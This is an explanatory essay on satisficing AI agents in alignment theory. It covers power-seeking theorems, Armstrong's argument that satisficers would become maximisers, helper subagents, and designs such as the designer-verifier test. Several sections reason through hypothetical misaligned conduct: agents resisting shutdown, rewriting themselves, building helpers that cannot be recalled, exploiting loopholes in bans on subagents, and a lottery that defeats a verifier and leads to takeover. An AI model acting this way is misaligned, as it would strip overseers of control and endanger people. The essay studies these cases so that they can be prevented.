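Another common version caps the utility function instead. The agent maximises E(min(U, c)), where min(U, c) is the smaller of U and the cap c. With a cap of nine, four paperclips have a utility of 4, while nine paperclips and a million paperclips both have a utility of 9. This agent is a maximiser, because min(U, 9) is itself a utility function. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory.

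The two functions assign different values to falling just short of the target. Suppose an agent can choose between eight paperclips for certain and a 10 per cent chance of nine. The capped agent takes the eight, because it values them at 8 and the gamble at 0.9. An agent that gets a utility of 1 for at least nine paperclips and 0 for fewer takes the gamble, because eight paperclips are worth nothing to it.

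### Putting the threshold on expected utility

Armstrong deliberately excluded the capped agent. His satisficer has an uncapped utility function U, and its threshold applies to the expected utility, E(U). A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* described the difference as one between min(E(U), 9) and E(min(U, 9)). The satisficer averages utility over the possible outcomes, then checks whether the average reaches nine. The capped agent lowers any utility above nine to nine before averaging.

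The difference shows up when both agents face the same three options:

| Option | E(U) | Satisficer with threshold 9 | Value to the capped agent, E(min(U, 9)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | Accepts | 9 |
| 90% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9 | Accepts | 8.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹, otherwise none | 10 | Accepts | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser chooses the last option, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The capped agent takes the guaranteed nine paperclips. The satisficer finds all three options acceptable.

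The capped agent keeps working after it has its nine paperclips, although until then it looks the most sensible of the three. Suppose it is 99.9999 per cent sure that it has counted them correctly. Its expected utility is then 9 × 0.999999 = 8.999991. If another count would raise its confidence to 99.99999 per cent, its expected utility would rise by about 0.000008. Its utility function includes no penalty to offset this tiny gain, so it counts again, and afterwards it may build better cameras or guard the paperclips against thieves. The satisficer doesn't have to do any of this, because it already accepted a 90 per cent chance.

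Armstrong's definition leaves open what a satisficer does if no option reaches nine. Under the formula min(E(U), 9), it then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, as a maximiser would. An agent that ranks options by this formula is not maximising the expected value of any utility function, because its preferences violate the independence axiom. It prefers a certain eight paperclips to none. If each of these is replaced with a coin toss between it and a thousand paperclips, the expected totals are 504 and 500. Both are above nine, so the agent is indifferent between the coin tosses, although independence requires it to prefer the first.

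### What the threshold prevents

A satisficer is not driven to gain more utility once it has reached its threshold. If the threshold is a million paperclips, it can stop there and spare a town that a maximiser would destroy to make one more paperclip.

A satisficer also need not act on every remote chance of an enormous reward, and may take the nine certain paperclips instead. But it has this freedom only when another option meets its threshold. If the best ordinary plan makes eight paperclips, only the gamble reaches the threshold, so the satisficer takes it, while the capped agent would take the eight. A threshold set slightly too high can therefore make a satisficer far more reckless than a capped agent.

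A satisficer also may not stay satisfied. If it chooses the 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips and the plan fails, it has none and has to start again. Designers might try to prevent this by requiring it to keep its expected utility at nine or more from then on. In the discussion of his post, Armstrong replied that the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached nine, since its estimate could not fall if it never received bad news.

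### What the threshold leaves undecided

A satisficer does not need to do anything extreme, but its criterion permits extreme plans. Armstrong later illustrated this with an agent that can meet its threshold by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could just press the button, or it could first turn the rest of the universe into cream cheese or write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction. It could even replace itself with a maximiser that presses the button. All of these plans meet the threshold, so the threshold gives us no reason to expect one over another.

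The definition of a satisficer does not require it to do the minimum necessary to reach its goal, though most people imagine that it does. That requirement would have to come from the tie-breaking rule, which selects among acceptable plans, and "minimum" could refer to time, energy, effort, or disturbance to the world. Suppose the rule is to choose the quickest acceptable plan. If the workshop needs an hour to make nine paperclips, but could make them in 59 minutes by diverting the town's electricity supply, the agent diverts the electricity. It is now minimising time instead of maximising paperclips, so it still sacrifices whatever its designers left out of its goal, in this case to save one minute.

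A designer could instead give the agent many thresholds, covering the town's electricity and everything else people care about. Armstrong argued that an agent with two targets is no different from an agent with one, because we can combine the targets. If the agent needs at least nine paperclips and nine staples, we can subtract nine from each count, define a new utility as the smaller result, and require its expected value to be at least 0.

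The combined requirement is stricter than two separate ones. A coin toss that yields twenty paperclips on heads and twenty staples on tails has an expected yield of ten of each, so it meets both thresholds separately. But it always leaves the agent with none of one item, nine short of the target, so it fails the combined requirement. Armstrong's critic thought that an agent with hundreds of targets would find it hard to meet them all while neglecting something else people value. This is plausible when the omitted value is correlated with the listed ones, but not when the agent can sacrifice it without affecting anything on the list.

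### Why satisficers also tend to seek power

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that even an agent that picks at random among acceptable plans tends to seek power. He and Prasad Tadepalli proved a general version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). An agent has more power, in this sense, when it can reach more outcomes. The standard example of seeking power is staying switched on, because an agent that has shut down can do nothing further.

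One of their examples involves three playing cards. Suppose the agent can go one way and choose between a jack and a queen, or go the other way and get a king. The cards have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the cards worth 10 and 5, and there are six ways to assign the utilities:

| Utilities of jack, queen, king | Satisficer's chance of taking the jack or queen | Maximiser's chance |
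|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

The satisficer favours the pair in two of the six cases and never favours the king. Averaged over all six, it goes towards the pair two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser does. This average is the same for any threshold that at least one card reaches. The satisficer looks only at the cards' utilities, so over all six assignments it takes each card equally often, and two of the three cards are in the pair.

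The king can stand for allowing people to switch the agent off, and the pair for staying on and making either paperclips or staples. In a world with more options, staying on might make a thousand outcomes possible. If 500 of them are acceptable, and so is being switched off, a satisficer that picks one of the acceptable outcomes at random allows people to switch it off only once in 501 times.

The proof uses two facts about such a satisficer. If we swap the utilities of two outcomes, its chances of choosing them also swap. And if we add outcomes to a set, its chance of choosing something from that set does not fall. Suppose the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, meaning that we can turn the smaller set into each copy by swapping the labels of outcomes. Then, for any utility function, the ways of reassigning its values to outcomes that make the agent favour the larger set outnumber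 those that make it favour the smaller one by at least n to 1. With the cards, n is 2 and the satisficer's count is two to none. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing a setting such as its utility function can redirect it in this way. Maximisers, minimisers and satisficers are all retargetable.

The assumption about tie-breaking matters most here. If the satisficer always takes the king when the king is acceptable, its chances of choosing from the pair become 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it now favours the king in four cases out of six. The theorem therefore does not cover a satisficer with a built-in preference for letting people switch it off. Such a preference is hard to specify for a world with far more than three outcomes.

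The theorem also counts every reassignment of utilities equally, including many that no designer would write. Someone who knew much about which utility functions designers choose could reach a different conclusion. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) specifies that the agent in the card example can bring about each outcome with certainty. This ability matters because choosing outcomes at random differs from acting at random. In the video game Pac-Man, random moves usually get the player eaten early, but a player that picks a random final position and steers towards it will usually have to survive the first level.

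A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might not try to take over the world, because the attempt would provoke opposition and modest requests would be more likely to succeed. Opposition would rule out a takeover if it lowered the plan's expected utility below the satisficer's threshold. But with a threshold of only nine paperclips, a takeover with a small chance of success could still meet the threshold if success would yield enough paperclips.

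Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that results like this one do not establish what the argument for existential risk from AI needs. Keeping more options open falls far short of taking control away from humanity. An agent that stays on for another hour keeps its options open without harming anyone. The theorem does undermine the idea that lowering an agent's ambitions is enough to make it indifferent to power, at least if the agent breaks ties at random.

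### Whether choosing less than the best can be rational

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can rationally choose an option it knows is worse than another. Michael Slote thinks it can. He imagines someone selling a house who accepts a satisfactory offer immediately, although waiting a few days for a better one would involve no cost or risk. The seller has modest wants, and the offer meets them.

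In 1984 Philip Pettit objected that whatever makes an option better is also a reason to choose it. If more money would be better for the seller, the seller has a reason to wait for it, and wanting to satisfice does not remove that reason. The best reply is that some goods may stop providing reasons once a person has enough of them. Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), finds satisficing very attractive if what matters is subjective, such as happiness. It does not seem irrational for someone who feels content after a good lunch to turn down a snack he would have enjoyed. The reply is harder to apply to an artificial agent whose utility function is supposed to record everything it wants. If the agent has no reason to want a tenth paperclip, its utility function should not assign ten paperclips a higher value than nine.

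Schmidtz defends satisficing as a way to stop a search, but not as a way to choose between options already in view. Someone who stops at the first acceptable house may have a better life overall, because the search competes with work, family and sleep. But suppose a seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same moment, and both are satisfactory. The seller cannot justify taking the lower offer by calling it satisfactory, because the higher one is satisfactory too. Schmidtz concludes that a choice is rational only if the chooser does not recognise clearly better reasons for an alternative. The hardest case for this condition comes from John Pollock. An immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting one more day is always better, but someone who always waits never drinks it. Schmidtz answers that picking some day is better than waiting forever, even though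 nothing justifies the particular day. An agent may therefore have to settle for less than it could have had, but his answer covers only cases in which no best option exists. A satisficer avoids the problem by drinking the wine once it is good enough.

Thorstad separates the rationality of an act from the rationality of the procedure that led to it, and applies a maximising standard to each. The hotel guest might reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles from the conference, then book a barely acceptable room for $149. Satisficing may have been the best way to decide, given the time and effort a fuller comparison would have taken. In Thorstad's view, the booking was still irrational because another room had a higher expected utility. The strongest reply draws on Simon's view that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. It seems odd to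 criticise the guest for missing a room that was not worth the effort of considering properly.

Thorstad answers with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly conclude that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Relying on quick thinking may have been a sensible policy, but people who learn of their mistake withdraw the answer rather than defend it as rational. The example shows that good policies can produce mistakes, but whether every such mistake is irrational is less clear, since people can also withdraw a reasonable guess after learning more.

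Simon, Schmidtz and Thorstad all defend satisficing partly because thinking takes time and effort, and this defence weakens as an agent gains computing power. Alignment theorists worry that the utility function leaves something out, and more computing power doesn't lessen that worry. If the buyer offering $210,000 plans to build a poisonous factory on the site, the lower offer may be better, although a utility function that counts only dollars ranks it lower. The designers therefore have a reason to want an agent that doesn't always take the higher offer, but the agent doesn't share that reason, because it judges both offers only by the dollars.

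## Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

A satisficer's designers want it to stop at enough, but its threshold doesn't require that anything it builds should stop there too. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to improve itself has a very easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn into a maximiser. He concluded that unless designers find very good rules against such moves, we should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers. The argument has four steps:

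1. A maximiser of U always takes the option with the highest expected U, while an otherwise equal satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. Expected U is therefore at least as high with the maximiser as with the satisficer.
2. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, a maximiser in its place would carry out that plan or a better one. Becoming a maximiser therefore reaches the threshold too.
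3. For an agent that can edit its own code, becoming a maximiser may be much simpler than carrying out the plan itself.
4. The satisficer takes the simplest route to its threshold, so it becomes a maximiser.

### Why the easy route matters

Step 1 is an inequality:

E(U | a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U | a satisficer of U exists)

One reader doubted the inequality, because a satisficer can prefer cautious strategies that a maximiser would reject. Suppose the workshop can either make nine paperclips for certain or take a gamble with a one in five chance of sixty and nothing otherwise. The satisficer may take the nine, while the maximiser takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 12. Armstrong replied that this caution is why the satisficer is worse at maximising expected utility. The inequality concerns averages, so it holds here even though many people would rather have the nine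 paperclips.

Armstrong allowed one exception, when other agents penalise maximisers. A wire supplier, for example, might refuse to deal with them. The comparison also holds only if the two agents are equally competent, since a maximiser with a faulty model of the workshop could easily do worse than a satisficer with a good one.

Even where the inequality holds, it gives the satisficer no reason to become a maximiser if leaving its code alone already meets the threshold. The satisficer would permit the change, but it wouldn't yet want it.

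Steps 3 and 4 supply the motive. Step 4 is a tie-breaking rule added to the definition of a satisficer, and the result depends on what the rule counts as simple. If the satisficer picks the plan that takes it the least computation, it may well become a maximiser, because it only has to change a few lines of code and the maximiser will do all the planning. If it picks the plan that uses the least electricity, including whatever its successors use, a maximiser that runs the machines for ever is one of the worst choices. If it leaves its code alone whenever that is acceptable, it remains a satisficer. The 2011 argument therefore works for satisficers that save their own effort and ignore their successors'.

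When a reader asked why a satisficer wouldn't be satisfied to remain one, Armstrong answered that remaining one might not reach the threshold. If it always did, the satisficer would be content to keep remaining one and would never get anything done. This is close to the procrastination paradox, and a deadline again helps. Suppose the workshop closes at six and making nine paperclips takes an hour. A satisficer that predicts its own later choices can accept waiting until four, but waiting past five would leave too little time, so it starts by five and makes nine paperclips while remaining a satisficer.

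Another reader objected that the argument follows trivially from a bad model of satisficing. If the utility function always ranks more paperclips higher, the threshold is an external restriction, which an agent will ignore if it can. The reader compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from the law whenever he likes. Armstrong replied that moving the threshold inside the utility function produces a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so either definition leads to a maximiser. The comparison also exaggerates the satisficer's motive, because the man would escape the law at the first opportunity to get more money, whereas a satisficer that already expects nine paperclips merely has no objection to more.

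### The game show

A reader posting as BruceyB described a case in which becoming a maximiser seems to be the only acceptable option, and Armstrong added a reference to it in his post. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, and she is about to play a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, he offers her ten.

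Before the toss, Sally considers what she would do after winning. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, because they meet her threshold. A maximiser would decline them and take the ten. The two designs therefore have these expected utilities:

Satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

Maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Sally would fall short of her threshold if she stayed as she is and would just reach it if she became a maximiser, so she rewrites herself as one. This argument does not depend on which route is easier. If a maximiser is the only successor she can approve, satisficing is not even reflectively consistent.

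A satisficer with a threshold of nine can safely approve a successor with the same threshold if that successor will expect at least nine whatever it learns. Sally's game breaks this condition. She gets eight if she loses the toss, so to average nine she must make up for it by getting ten if she wins, but an agent that stops at nine does not collect the extra one.

But Sally's threshold does not force her to accept the first prize. After she wins, declining it leads to ten paperclips, which also meets her threshold, so a tie-breaking rule has to decide. If she takes the first prize with probability p, her expected utility before the toss is:

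½ × 8 + ½ × (9p + 10(1 − p)) = 9 − p/2

This reaches nine only if p is 0. If Sally tossed a second coin to choose between the prizes, she would expect 8.75 and would still need to change. If she always chose the larger of two acceptable prizes, she would expect nine and would not need to change.

She could also raise her threshold. With a threshold of 9.5, nine paperclips would no longer be acceptable after a win, so she would decline them and take the ten. She would expect nine before the toss, which meets her present threshold of nine. The candidates compare as follows:

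| Candidate successor | Prize after a win | Expected utility before the toss | Does Sally approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 9, takes the first acceptable prize | 9 | 8.5 | No |
| Threshold 9, tosses a coin between acceptable prizes | 9 or 10 | 8.75 | No |
| Threshold 9, takes the largest acceptable prize | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Threshold 9.5, takes the first acceptable prize | 10 | 9 | Yes |
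| Maximiser | 10 | 9 | Yes |

Raising the threshold will not always work. Suppose a second show offers nine paperclips and then ten after heads, and eleven and then twelve after tails, and Sally's threshold is now eleven. She approves a maximiser, because it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 12 = 11. But a satisficer that takes the first acceptable prize, and gets nothing if neither is acceptable, expects less than eleven whatever its threshold. With a threshold of nine, it expects 10. With 9.5 it expects 10.5, because it gets ten after heads but takes eleven after tails. With 11.5 it expects only 6, because it gets twelve after tails but nothing after heads.

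If the successor instead takes the best prize on offer whenever nothing meets its threshold, a threshold of 11.5 works, because the successor gets ten after heads and twelve after tails. However, with a high enough threshold, such a satisficer always takes the best prize, just as a maximiser does. If we still count it as a satisficer, we can nearly always find one for Sally to approve, but we can then infer very little about how her successor will behave from the fact that it is a satisficer.

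### Choosing the whole plan in advance

One reader objected that Sally's first game is already worth nine paperclips to her, so she has no need to rewrite herself. This is true only if she will decline the first prize. An agent that values a game by its best plan, without asking whether it will follow that plan, would see no need to rewrite itself and would then collect an average of 8.5 paperclips.

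Sally can adopt the better plan without rewriting herself if she runs on updateless decision theory, because she then applies her threshold to whole policies. Before the toss, accepting the first prize is worth 8.5 and declining it is worth 9, so only declining meets her threshold. If she wins, she still declines the prize, even though nine paperclips would now be enough.

Armstrong inferred that timeless satisficers, meaning ones that choose in this way, would already behave as maximisers in many situations. They do so in Sally's game because her threshold equals the most any policy can achieve. If her threshold were 8.7, every policy with 9 − p/2 ≥ 8.7 would be acceptable, so she could take the first prize up to 60 per cent of the time. Another commenter noted that an updateless satisficer can still use its original tie-breaking rule when several strategies meet the threshold, so it stays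 closer to the original agent than a maximiser does.

Armstrong added that an updateless satisficer with limited computing power might become a maximiser as a precaution, in case it could not work out all the right strategies beforehand. This makes sense if the agent expects to face games like Sally's that it hasn't planned for. But it could take a milder precaution, such as preferring the larger of two acceptable prizes in unforeseen situations.

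If Sally chooses between whole policies, her choices in the game show are consistent again, because she can remain a satisficer and still expect nine. This doesn't make her stable, because "become a maximiser, then play" also has an expected value of nine, and she accepts it as readily as the policy of playing as a satisficer.

### Consistent for Yudkowsky, not always for Armstrong

Yudkowsky called satisficers reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Armstrong wrote in 2017 that they are not even reflectively consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximisers.

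The two claims are compatible once we specify the property and the situation. If the property is "has a threshold of nine and takes the first acceptable prize", no candidate with it is good enough in Sally's first game, and Armstrong is right. If the property is "accepts whatever meets some threshold", with the number and the tie-breaking rule left open, Sally approves two satisficers in the table, and Yudkowsky's description holds. His description also holds for the narrower property in any situation where such a satisficer can expect at least nine paperclips. Armstrong claimed only that there are exceptions, and one game is enough to show that. Sally's game is contrived, as BruceyB admitted, but its structure is common. For example, a workshop that loses a day's output to a power cut may need a surplus on other days to keep its average up.

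In every version of the game, a maximiser reaches Sally's threshold, so she approves it. She would avoid this only if no maximiser in her environment were good enough to qualify, or if her criterion counted against maximisers.

An agent whose utility is capped at nine paperclips sometimes has a reason not to build a paperclip maximiser as its successor, because it values only the first nine paperclips the successor would make. If it expects the successor to give up nine certain paperclips for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹, it refuses to build the successor. If the successor would certainly make a million paperclips, the capped agent scores nine whether or not it builds the successor, so it is indifferent. The cap therefore protects against building a maximiser only because the maximiser accepts long odds, and this protection disappears when taking over the world is a safe way to get nine paperclips.

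### Building a helper

A satisficer may leave its own code alone and still create a maximiser. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the real difficulty. Building a maximising assistant to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to reach a threshold, and the assistant may continue unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied. Another commenter pointed out that the assistant need not be a maximiser to be dangerous. A machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, with no planning ability, could use up a great deal of wire.

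These helpers count as successors, so they do not change the conclusion about stability. But a satisficer can use them to get around the obvious precaution of storing its code where it cannot edit it. A commenter on *The subagent problem is really hard* (Armstrong, 2015), which concerns agents that other agents create, suggested specialised hardware for this purpose and noted that humans are powerful minds that cannot readily build others like themselves. Armstrong agreed that such a restriction was possible but called it another point of failure. The AI might learn about its own design by watching how people run it, and a world that has built one AI will have many tools for building more.

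Switching the satisficer off once it has its paperclips does not help either if its helper keeps running. In *Stopping Superintelligence*, Tyler considered how to build a very intelligent agent that does not object to being switched off. He suggested that the agent treat any minions it makes as part of its own body, make sure they are switched off with it, and keep track of outside subcontractors so that it can tell them to stop. This would work for a workshop whose machines all obey one controller, but much less well if the most effective helper is one the satisficer cannot recall. The threshold gives the satisficer no reason to avoid building such a helper.

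### Forbidding maximisers

Designers could instead add a rule that the satisficer must never become or build a maximiser. They would then have to define a maximiser. A rule against agents that maximise the number of paperclips permits an agent that maximises paperclips plus a millionth of the number of staples, and it permits a satisficer with a threshold of 10⁵⁰. The rule also has to cover later generations. If it forbids only maximisers, Sally may build a satisficer without the rule, which may then build a maximiser. She must therefore refuse to build any successor that lacks the rule, so the rule itself has to be reflectively stable.

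A wider rule against building any agent would need a definition of an agent, which is hard to give. *The subagent problem is really hard* asks whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. Armstrong's best suggestion was to look for things that plan and react. For example, a meteor heading for Earth ought to have a large effect on the future, but a planning agent would divert it, so the effect would be small. He pointed out, however, that an AI restricted by this definition could build helpers that do not react in whatever way the test measures.

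A few months later, in *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) described an imperfect definition as an excuse to create a subagent that skirts its limits. Suppose the designers require that nothing continue the AI's work if the AI stops. The AI then has a reason to build powerful helpers that would carefully undo their own influence if someone destroyed it. The helpers meet this requirement but remain as powerful as before in the meantime.

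Armstrong also tried to measure agency by how much information a helper uses. In his example, a paperclip lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the rest. The AI will be asleep when someone announces the right door, so it sends a robot. A robot that picks at random has a 1 per cent chance of success, while one that listens to the announcement is certain to succeed. The gap shows that the second robot is processing information. Adding guards whom the robot has to shoot or persuade would extend the scale. Armstrong expected the idea to fail without something more. The self-copying paperclip machine is one reason to agree, because it would process very little information and could still do enormous damage.

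Armstrong and a commenter there both suspected that removing an AI's incentive to build subagents would be easier than forbidding it to build them. An ordinary satisficer already lacks most of that incentive, because outside cases such as the game show it gains nothing by its own standard from building a maximiser. It therefore has little reason to hunt for loopholes in a ban, but it does not avoid them either, and the first acceptable plan it finds may use one. Designers would have to give it a reason to refuse such plans, perhaps by setting an upper limit on acceptable expected utility as well as a lower one.

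### Armstrong's repairs of 2015

Armstrong had tried to give satisficers such a reason in March 2015. *Defining a limited satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) starts from the informal idea of an agent that pursues a goal without making huge changes to the world, and would rather fail than make them. People usually choose a threshold after looking at how hard the goal is, and Armstrong wanted to automate that choice as well, so the agent's threshold is not a fixed number.

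He listed conditions that a proper satisficer for U should meet. Its existence should make little difference to other agents with many different goals, and they should gain little by changing its goal or trading with it. It should not have large effects for small gains. It should also not effectively help a U-maximiser or effectively resist a U-minimiser. The condition about helping a U-maximiser bears directly on the 2011 argument, because nothing would help a U-maximiser more than creating it.

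The conditions describe the behaviour Armstrong wanted but not how to produce it, and commenters showed that a threshold tends to work against those conditions. Suppose a thief keeps taking paperclips from the workshop. A satisficer with a fixed threshold of nine does little while it has nine, but once the thief threatens to leave it with eight, it will use every resource it has to stop him. Armstrong replied that he wanted to avoid this kind of behaviour, and that he was following the intuition about satisficers more than the formal definition.

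One commenter proposed that the agent examine plans in order, starting with those that need the least effort and have the fewest harmful side effects. To keep a room at the right brightness, it would consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. This gives good results if the measure of side effects is sound. But the measure must include what successors will do, as the satisficer that used no paint showed, or writing a maximiser may come near the top of the list. Another commenter noted that the proposal assumes disturbing the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips and killing everyone is about as easy as just making ten paperclips, an agent that minimises effort has little reason to choose the harmless plan. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he wanted to penalise such effects directly.

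Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, then proposed using two maximisers with partly opposed goals to produce one limited agent. The designer aims for a high value of U and a low value of another quantity, V. It does not yet know what U and V are, only that U has an upper limit that is easy to approach. It can only write a general design for a satisficer, into which people later insert U. The verifier aims for a high value of V and gives U very slight weight. It sees the designer's reasoning and decides only whether people may build the satisficer.

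Suppose U turns out to be the number of paperclips, up to nine, and V the amount of copper left in the ground. The designer would not write a satisficer that increased the copper, and the verifier would veto one that reduced it, so the satisficer has to make its nine paperclips and leave the copper alone. Since V could have been almost anything, the designer has to write an agent that leaves almost everything alone. An agent that built a paperclip maximiser would affect copper, electricity and much else, so it should fail the test. Armstrong thought at the time the construction seemed to work.

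A commenter called jessicata found a way round the test. The test limits changes in the expected value of V, but a gamble can leave that value unchanged while making every outcome extreme. Suppose V would ordinarily have an expected value of 20, a V-maximiser could raise it to 100, and a V-minimiser could lower it to −100. A satisficer that handed the world to the maximiser with probability 0.6 and to the minimiser with probability 0.4 would keep the expected value at 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. In jessicata's version, the satisficer picks one agent at random from a large collection of such agents with different goals, after adjusting their probabilities so that the expected value of almost every V stays close to what it was. The chosen agent then takes over, and it very probably cares about something far from human values.

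Armstrong had argued that the satisficer could not destroy what people care about without being noticed, because removing human opposition would make almost any later agent's goal easier to achieve and so change that goal's expected value. The lottery cancels this change by also giving the opposite goal a suitable chance. Armstrong had also suggested replacing the average over different choices of V with something closer to the worst case. That would expose a plan that badly lowered the expected value of a few quantities, but it would not obviously expose a lottery that keeps the expected value of nearly every individual quantity steady.

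The design might still work if the collection of possible goals gave human values a reasonable probability, as jessicata suggested. The verifier might then protect those values by vetoing any satisficer that threatened them. Designers would first need a description of the world that could express human values. If the description left out people's minds, for example, a satisficer could lobotomise everyone without changing the expected value of any quantity in the description.

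## Agents that keep expected utility within a range

An upper limit on acceptable expected utility would give a satisficer a reason not to build a maximiser, because a maximiser would usually push expected utility above that limit. A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* proposed an agent that wants its expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11, and argued that it would strictly prefer to stay as it is. Armstrong interpreted this agent as another maximiser with a bounded utility function, but the reader's limits applied to the expected number of paperclips, not the actual number.

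Armstrong studied a wider class of such agents in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). He offered them as a counterexample to the idea that almost any agent able to rewrite itself will become an expected utility maximiser. Each agent maximises f(E(U)), where f turns an expected utility into a score. As expected utility increases, f must rise over some ranges and fall over others.

### What an upper limit rules out

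An ordinary satisficer also maximises a function of E(U). Its f is 0 below the threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards, so it rises once and never falls. For any two options p and q, it follows that:

If E(U | p) > E(U | q), then f(E(U | p)) ≥ f(E(U | q))

The option with the highest expected utility therefore always has the highest score, although other options may tie with it, so a satisficer can always approve a maximiser, whatever its threshold. If the range has an upper limit, f drops to 0 above that limit and this is no longer guaranteed. An agent with a range of 9 to 11 gives a score of 1 to a program expected to make ten paperclips and 0 to one expected to make sixteen. It still permits maximising if the best available program is expected to make only ten.

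The satisficer's criterion is not a form of expected utility maximisation, but this does not make the satisficer resist becoming a maximiser. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of giving a learning agent an objective. One of them applies a function to the agent's expected total reward, as Armstrong's agents do. The paper proves that this method can rank policies in ways that no utility function over complete histories can reproduce. For example, an agent may want a certain course of events to have a probability of at least one half, and not care how much higher it goes. A utility function that favoured those events would always favour a higher probability of them, so this agent is not an expected utility maximiser. It has no objection to becoming one, though, because it does not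 mind if the probability rises above one half.

### Three actions, one removed at random

In Armstrong's main example, three actions set U to 0, 5 and 10. The agent wants E(U) to be above 4 and below 6. A random draw will remove one of the actions, and the agent will then choose between the other two. Each of the three possible pairs has a probability of 1/3. A pure policy, meaning one that involves no coin tosses, specifies a choice from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them:

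| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Implied ranking, best first | E(U) | In range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0, 5, 10 | 1.67 | No |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 3.33 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5, 0, 10 | 3.33 | No |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | None | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | None | 5 | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10, 0, 5 | 6.67 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5, 10, 0 | 6.67 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10, 5, 0 | 8.33 | No |

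The two acceptable policies are intransitive. One chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, and the other does the reverse. Each chooses every action once, so its expected utility is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5. Every transitive policy differs from one of these two by a single choice, which changes the expected utility by 5/3 or 10/3 and puts it outside the range. The agent therefore rejects the policy in the last row, which a maximiser of U would follow.

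No utility function over the three outcomes produces the same set of acceptable policies. Suppose a function v made the first intransitive policy optimal. Then v(0) ≥ v(5) ≥ v(10) ≥ v(0), so v gives all three outcomes the same value. All eight policies would then be optimal, including the six that Armstrong's agent rejects.

Letting the utility function depend on which pair remains does not solve this. Such a function could make one intransitive policy uniquely optimal by rewarding the choice of 0 from the first pair, 5 from the second and 10 from the third, since any single policy maximises some utility function over histories. But no such function makes both intransitive policies optimal and no others. They choose differently from every pair, so if both are optimal, both actions are optimal in each pair, and so is every combination of actions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024)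 proves in general that, when the reward function depends only on the latest step, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had found the same pattern in a smaller case, where the task is to use each of two actions in exactly one of two situations. Any reward function that makes both ways of doing this optimal also makes using the same action twice optimal. To see how common such tasks are, they generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies optimal. Such sets became more common as the policies within a set became less alike. Armstrong's two policies differ on every pair, so they are as unlike as two policies can be.

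### Waiting, tossing coins and binding oneself

The agent can wait for the draw to see which actions remain, then take 5 if it is available and otherwise toss a fair coin between 0 and 10. It need not commit itself to intransitive choices beforehand. Each of these choices has an expected utility of 5, so each is acceptable when the agent makes it, and the whole plan is acceptable before the draw. Armstrong therefore describes the agent as stable under self-modification.

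By Yudkowsky's definitions, the agent is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it would also approve other kinds of successor. One tosses a coin whichever pair remains, which also gives an expected utility of 5. Another maximises a different utility function, which assigns 1 to the outcome worth 5 and 0 to the other two. If this maximiser tosses a coin to break ties, it makes the same choices as the waiting agent. In this example, the upper limit stops the agent from becoming a maximiser of U, but it can still become a maximiser of another utility function.

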